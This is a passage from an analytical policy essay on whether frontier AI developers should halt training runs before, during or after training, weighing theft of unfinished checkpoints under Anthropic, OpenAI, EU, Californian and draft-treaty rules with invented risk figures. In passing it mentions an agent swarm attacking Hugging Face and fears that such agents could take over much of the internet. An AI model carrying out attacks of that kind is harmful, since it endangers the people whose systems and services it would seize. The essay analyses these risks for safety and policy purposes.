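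The last provision explicitly covered unfinished models, but only by stopping their training. It didn't specify what Anthropic would do with the checkpoints it already had. The promise to delete weights arguably applied to them too, since a checkpoint consists of weights, but this was not explicit in the policy.

Version 2.2 also did not require ASL-3 security to protect against insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. These are the people most able to take a checkpoint if a pause turned them against the company.

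In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In the passage on the November delay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that the next generation would require "a higher standard of alignment and security". He did not name a security level there or say what would happen to a model that failed to meet the standard during training. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, which leaves the decision to the company's judgement in a way the older policy did not.

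OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the second version, from April 2025, models with High capability need safeguards before release, and models with Critical capability also need them during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for the Critical level.

Press accounts of the Astra case differ on what this duty required. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold, while Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow down until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI paused some training and let other Astra work continue under stricter rules. It could argue that it had not yet confirmed Critical capability in August, or that the stricter rules were the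 safeguards the framework called for.

The instruction to halt concerns what OpenAI does next. The framework's security requirements would presumably still cover the existing weights, but a halt does not by itself require OpenAI to take them offline, restrict who can read them or delete them. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment, and it could add such a requirement in that revision.

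### European and Californian rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule for stopped runs. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. Signatories commit to protecting their most capable models "along the entire model lifecycle", until each model's parameters are publicly available for download or "securely deleted".

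Under this wording, a developer could not relax its security just because training had stopped. Its protections must account for insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is roughly RAND's SL3. The Code also calls for a register of everywhere a company stores a model's parameters, which would make later deletion much easier.

The commitment concerns parameters, so it does not clearly cover the optimizer state, although a thief hardly needs that. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, so a company's obligations to the EU are less clear for a model that it stops training halfway and never releases.

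California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer. A halted run's weights are unreleased, but this duty may not extend to them, because the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and the run may have stopped before reaching that number. The law still covers the company, since its definition of a developer includes companies that have started a training run and intend to pass that threshold.

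This could matter often, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations even when complete. SB 53 also treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer whose checkpoint was stolen might therefore have no duty to report it under that provision until someone had been hurt.

A framework document from METR (2025), which draws on both the Code and SB 53, describes how developers compare a model's risks with set levels before deciding whether to continue development, release or use. A decision not to continue doesn't by itself lock away or delete the files already on disk.

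### A draft international agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that does mention checkpoints. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of AI that far exceeds human ability. Its draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Several provisions deal with unfinished models:

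- A country must give checkpoints from a monitored run to the treaty's technical body on request.
- The technical body can order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.
- A country that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, and may resume it only with the technical body's approval.

The articles on training don't specify how a country should store the checkpoints of a halted run, or whether it should ever delete them. The draft is much stricter about chips, counting even broken ones as working until the technical body has certified their destruction. It has no similar procedure for weights. Scher and colleagues explain that their framework focuses on preventing training, and that controls on running existing models would have to be more invasive.

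Handing over checkpoints could create a new risk of theft, because each transfer puts a copy in another place. The draft requires the technical body to have robust security, but also to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Another article bars countries from gaining access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. That presumably protects the checkpoints, but few developers would want to rely on a presumption, so the drafters would need to resolve the conflict between the two provisions explicitly.

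The draft would partly limit what anyone could do with an old checkpoint. It counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, which it caps at 10²³ operations. For a model the size of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, that allows about 400 billion tokens, more than Olmo 3 32B needed for its entire mid-training. A developer could therefore apply to finish a halted pretraining run's learning-rate decay and mid-training within the limit, but inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve.

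A thief would not ask for approval, so the rules on chips matter more. The draft treaty requires monitoring only for clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen can run a trillion-weight model at 8 bits, so someone with a stolen checkpoint from late in RL could use it on hardware the treaty leaves unmonitored. Finishing the training of an earlier checkpoint there would take much longer, since the team estimates that 16 H100s need about a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴.

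## Is it safer to stop before, during or after training?

As far as theft is concerned, the argument for stopping a run early has three premises:

1. A thief can steal a finished dangerous model.
2. An unfinished model is less useful to a thief than a finished one.
3. Nobody can steal a model whose training hasn't begun.

The conclusion is that the earlier a developer stops, the less it risks. The premises are all roughly true, but whether the conclusion holds also depends on how well the developer protects its files, how long it stops and what else is on its servers.

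### Testing the premises

A determined thief could probably steal a finished model. Outside estimates put the leading developers' security at or below SL3, which a capable state could probably overcome. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) cites press reports of outside researchers getting into Anthropic's systems. But the difficulty of theft varies widely. A finished model that serves millions of customers is much more exposed than one on disconnected disks in a locked room.

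A thief mostly cares whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, so an unfinished model may already be more dangerous than its finished predecessor, even though it is usually less useful than it would be once finished.

A training run that never starts produces no weights to steal, but thieves could still target the company's previous model. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, points out that thieves could misuse a company's algorithmic discoveries even if the company never built a dangerous model.

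The three premises lead to the conclusion only if we also assume that the pause is equally long and the protection equally good no matter when the run stops.

### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. The numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter:

risk = chance of theft during the pause × share of the training work that the theft saves

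If the chance of theft is 1% a month, the chance over six months is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. The shares in the table come from the earlier example, in which pretraining and post-training cost the same. A checkpoint from 80% of the way through pretraining saves a thief 40% of the work, and one from halfway through RL saves 75%.

| Where the run stops | Share of work saved | Six months at 1% a month | Six months at 0.2% a month | Two years at 1% a month |
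|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Late in pretraining | 0.4 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Halfway through RL | 0.75 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 16.1% |
| After training | 1 | 5.9% | 1.2% | 21.4% |

Stopping earlier is safer within each column, but the order can reverse between columns. Better protection can make a finished model less risky than a late pretraining checkpoint. If the checkpoint has a 1% monthly risk of theft, the finished model is equally risky at about 0.4% and about half as risky at 0.2%. Longer storage can also reverse the order. If both have a 1% monthly risk, a pretraining checkpoint kept for more than about 16 months is riskier than a finished model kept for six months.

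Such reversals could easily happen. A developer may lock away a finished model that nobody needs but keep an unfinished one in use for research.

The zeros in the top row stay the same whatever the protection or duration, but they don't include the risk that the previous model is stolen. If that model is worth 0.3 as much to a thief as the planned one, stopping before pretraining carries a risk of about 1.8%, not far below the 2.3% for stopping late in pretraining. If it is worth 0.5 as much, it is more attractive than the late pretraining checkpoint, and a thief who can take both gains little from the checkpoint. Not starting the next model therefore reduces the risk of theft less for developers who already have a strong model on their servers.

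Saved work is also only a rough measure of harm, because thieves differ in what they can do with a checkpoint. A state with a site like Horinger could finish the model in the earlier example from either checkpoint in about two months at most. To that state, the two checkpoints might be worth 0.9 and 0.95 of the finished model, giving risks of 5.3% and 5.6%. To a criminal group that can run a model but not train one, they might be worth 0.05 and 0.8, giving risks of 0.3% and 4.7%. Stopping during pretraining greatly reduces the risk from criminals but barely reduces the risk from states, which are also the most likely to break in.

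### When the run resumes

Most developers that pause intend to continue, so a pause before training may only delay when there is a finished model to steal. Whether the delay helps depends on what the developer does in the meantime.

Suppose a developer will have a finished model worth stealing for one year, and a six-month security project would reduce the monthly chance of theft from 1% to 0.2%. Ignoring the time that training takes, the chance that someone steals the finished model is:

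- 11.4% if the developer never does the security project, however long it waits before training;
- 7.0% if it trains first and improves security while the finished model is on its servers;
- 2.4% if it improves security before it starts training.

If the developer instead pauses late in pretraining to do the project and then finishes the model, the total risk is just under 5%, because a thief could take the unfinished checkpoint during the pause. Stopping before training is therefore the safest of these options, but almost entirely because of the security work. A developer that delays a run by six months without improving its security faces the same risk six months later.

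By this reasoning, Anthropic chose the right order when it decided to improve the security of its weights before pretraining its next model. But six weeks is a short time for such a project.

### Stopping before there is evidence

A developer can test a model only once it exists, and by then someone can steal it. If a developer stops before pretraining, it has no test results to show that the new model would have been dangerous, and managers, investors and customers may reasonably ask why it stopped.

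Evidence can arrive late, as it did with OpenAI's Astra. A rule requiring OpenAI to stop once it confirmed Critical hacking ability would have taken effect 25 days later than one requiring it to stop at first suspicion. Stopping at either point would have left a very capable model on disk.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes a related objection to stopping too soon. He thinks the pause many people called for in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying the risks of advanced AI on them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. On this view, if developers stop before a model has these abilities, researchers gain time but have no suitable model to study.

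One reply is that developers can forecast a dangerous skill by training a series of smaller models all the way through RL, testing each for the skill, and extrapolating. If three trial models, each with four times the compute of the last, solved 5%, 10% and 20% of a set of hacking tasks, the developer might expect the next to solve about 40%. These scores are much more informative than the pretraining loss, which can hide late gains in a single skill. But the method works only if the trial models already have some of the skill. If only the largest models have it, all three trial models will probably score zero, which is consistent with almost any result for the large model.

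*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "pause button" that would stop training runs above a certain amount of compute. It rejects tests for dangerous abilities as the main trigger because such tests can't cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Compute is measurable and known in advance, so a limit on it can apply before a run begins.

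The limit is hard to set. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals. Pretraining for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at about 7.6 × 10²⁴, would have stayed below it. They expect this kind of problem, since better methods get more from the same compute. They suggest that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than its predecessors needed. Results from finished models would then determine where the next runs have to stop. The limit would still be crude, but if the regulator acted quickly, it would lag by at most one generation of models.

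A hardware limit on compute could also create the problem of halted runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss chips that enforce a ceiling on training. If such a chip stopped a run at the ceiling, the developer would have a checkpoint from just below the limit. Requiring a licence for the whole run before training starts avoids this.

Others reply that waiting for proof is a mistake. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. The failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September is a small example of this. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little, and that people would be very unlikely to forget to restart something so valuable.

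Whether Grace is right about the downsides of stopping depends on who stops. If everyone does, the main downside is a delay in the benefits of AI, which Amodei thinks could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. If only one company or country stops, it may also fall behind a less careful one. Westover lists among the smaller drawbacks of relying on safety assessments that we might pause for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first.

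### What a stop does not reach

Research that reduces the compute needed for training can continue after a run stops. Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that governments would find it much harder to restrain progress in algorithms than access to chips. As methods improve, the same number of uncontrolled chips can train a stronger model. A thief would also need less compute to finish training a stolen checkpoint, perhaps using methods the paused developer has discovered in the meantime.

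Even a fairly strict pause can add to what a thief could steal. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) considers requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, which would rule out frontier training. It warns that companies might generate data in advance for later runs, and that their staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A company might therefore end the pause with a better data pipeline than it had before.

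Proposals for a lasting stop therefore tend to cover research too. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict some research, because AI could otherwise keep improving under a ban on large training runs. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible so that work on safe, specialised AI can continue. Restricting research would leave less for thieves to steal in the long run, but it is far more intrusive than halting a run.

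Stopping pretraining alone may achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that Anthropic's six-week delay, with other research continuing, puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate covers the speed of progress, not theft, so it excludes any benefit from better security.

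A cap on research compute would affect more of the process. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor check the figures, and move compute from improving AI to safety research and serving customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

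Such a cap slows training runs instead of stopping them. In one of their examples, the share of compute spent on improving capabilities falls from 64% to 19%. If a run's compute fell in proportion, a run that used to take three months would take about ten. The developer would have partly trained checkpoints on its active systems for about seven months longer, and couldn't lock them away because it would need them to continue training. But the finished model would also exist about seven months later, so the cap could either increase or reduce the overall risk of theft.

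### Giving rivals time

A developer that pauses alone can fall behind its competitors even if no one steals its checkpoints. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic had earlier argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats that remark from another newsletter and doubts that Amodei's own measures match the danger he describes. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that stopping and then resuming in a worse position looks like a blunder, though he is more open to choosing a slower pace.

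Carlsmith distinguishes two cases that people often confuse. In the first, which he calls "burning a lead", a company uses part of its lead for safety work and is still ahead when it resumes. In the second, a company stops for longer than its lead, or stops without one, and so drops out of the race. It can then no longer prevent others from taking the risks it wanted to avoid, though it can still publish safety research.

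Theft makes it harder to tell how large a lead is. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Much Chinese progress comes from learning from American models' outputs and using American algorithms, both of which would stop improving. If the lead is six months, the middle of that range, Chinese developers would advance at about half their usual speed during a halt, so a six-week halt across the US would shorten the lead by about three weeks. A halt by one company would slow Chinese progress less, since Chinese developers could keep learning from the others.

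The group even suggests that pausing could enlarge the lead if companies used the time to improve security. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead but a rival can steal each new model within a month, so the effective lead is only one month. If the leader pauses for six months, the rival, working at half speed, closes three months of the gap. If the leader's weights are secure by then, its effective lead is six months. These numbers are invented too, and the conclusion fails if six months is too short to build a system that keeps a state out, or if no system could, as some of RAND's experts thought.

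Critics have also questioned how much a lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei, in his September essay, asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter as well. If he is right, developers can pause for longer than they think, and stolen weights are also less decisive than the usual argument about rivals implies.

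A rival would not necessarily use the time to race ahead either. In a simple two-country example from Carlsmith, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. You would want to race if you expected the other country to race, but if you expected it to hold back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Mutual restraint can therefore be stable once each country expects it of the other. Carlsmith stresses that real governments may have different beliefs or values, and that some might race regardless.

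Halted runs could make that kind of trust harder to keep. If both countries stopped partway through large runs, each would have a checkpoint that the other could steal and try to finish training in secret. If both stopped before such runs began, a country that cheated would have to do all the training itself, which takes more chips and time and is easier to detect.

### Finishing the model for defence

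A finished model can also help the people who have to protect it. Westover accepts that poor security doesn't automatically mean companies should pause now, since they might do better to continue until models can help secure their systems, and pause then. OpenAI has some evidence that models can do this, since its strongest models found previously unknown flaws in its training environment. In his November essay, Amodei expects well-made AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones.

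The earlier security example can be adapted to test this. Suppose the finished model helps engineers so much that the six-month project takes two months. The developer then has two months at a 1% monthly risk of theft and ten at 0.2%, for a total of about 3.9% over the year. That is much lower than the 7.0% for finishing the model without such help, but higher than the 2.4% for doing the security work first. An early stop therefore still has the lower risk of theft in this example, but finishing the model would give the developer a powerful defensive tool months sooner, which it could share with others who need it.

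A developer may not need the new model to find flaws, though. Its existing models can also look for them, and the theft of those models would do no more harm than before. The argument for finishing training is strongest if the new model can find flaws that existing ones miss and an attacker is likely to find those flaws soon. It is weakest if the developer already has a long list of known problems and too few people to fix them.

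The same question arises for safety research. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, argued that a pause would limit researchers to testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. It also predicted that research would move underground or to countries with looser rules, and that progress might be more sudden afterwards. Today's models are far stronger, and Amodei's September essay calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" to explain why slowing down makes sense now when it didn't in 2023. Having such models to study also weakens the case for finishing a still more capable one for that purpose.

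The AI Futures Project argues in its August proposals that extra time is more valuable late in AI development, because stronger models can then help with alignment and governance. That favours continuing for now and slowing down later. But if protection against theft and copying is weak, the group adds, it may be better to spend more of that extra time at lower capability levels, so that competitors have less to take. A developer that could protect its weights would have a reasonable case for stopping later, but none of the leading developers seems able to do that yet.

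### Where the main authors would stop

Amodei would rather slow AI development than halt training. In September, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. The attack on Hugging Face worried him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. His three-step plan started with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among democracies and then with countries such as China.

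The November essay proposes rules that would apply at several stages. Companies would have to assess the risks, including security risks, each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. A government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Amodei opposes a general pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, sees great benefits in AI and thinks it can be built safely. He would instead stop a particular run, even before it began, if the evidence called for it.

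The AI Futures Project wants to stop sooner and more broadly. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, possibly through the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety will take. Lifland expects it to require many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, so he doesn't think domestic measures can make the risk very small. In August, the group was divided about how good it would be to slow down aggressively right away.

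Westover also favors acting early because a promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe, whereas a company that stops now makes a visible sacrifice. A late stop might also come as a surprise and leave too little time for negotiations. This supports stopping before a large run rather than partway through, since the decision comes sooner. However, a company that abandons months of work gives up more and so sends a stronger signal.

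Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees the choice of stopping point as part of a larger problem. Amodei's strategy assumes that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness makes things worse and that safeguards mostly work for today's systems, but he considers Anthropic's best practice "still woefully inadequate" for what is coming. He also doubts that Anthropic must lead the race to set an example, since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can do so, which weakens one reason for a leading company not to pause. He largely agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and he backs the call for federal rules that states could strengthen.

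Several of these arguments discuss theft. Anthropic gave the security of its weights as a main reason for its delay. The AI Futures Project treats theft as a reason to slow down before models become dangerous, and it wants US companies to become secure against attacks by nation states. Unfinished models get much less attention. Scher and colleagues address them directly in their draft treaty. Westover comes close when he warns about theft from a company nearing a dangerous model, and Amodei wants evaluators to examine training processes as well as completed models.

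The AI Futures Project's August proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A model from a halted run has no completion date. If an auditor counted from the day of the halt, the company could use the model for research nine months later and would have a reason to keep the checkpoint where its researchers can reach it. An auditor could instead bar the model until it finished training, which would give the company a reason to resume the run.
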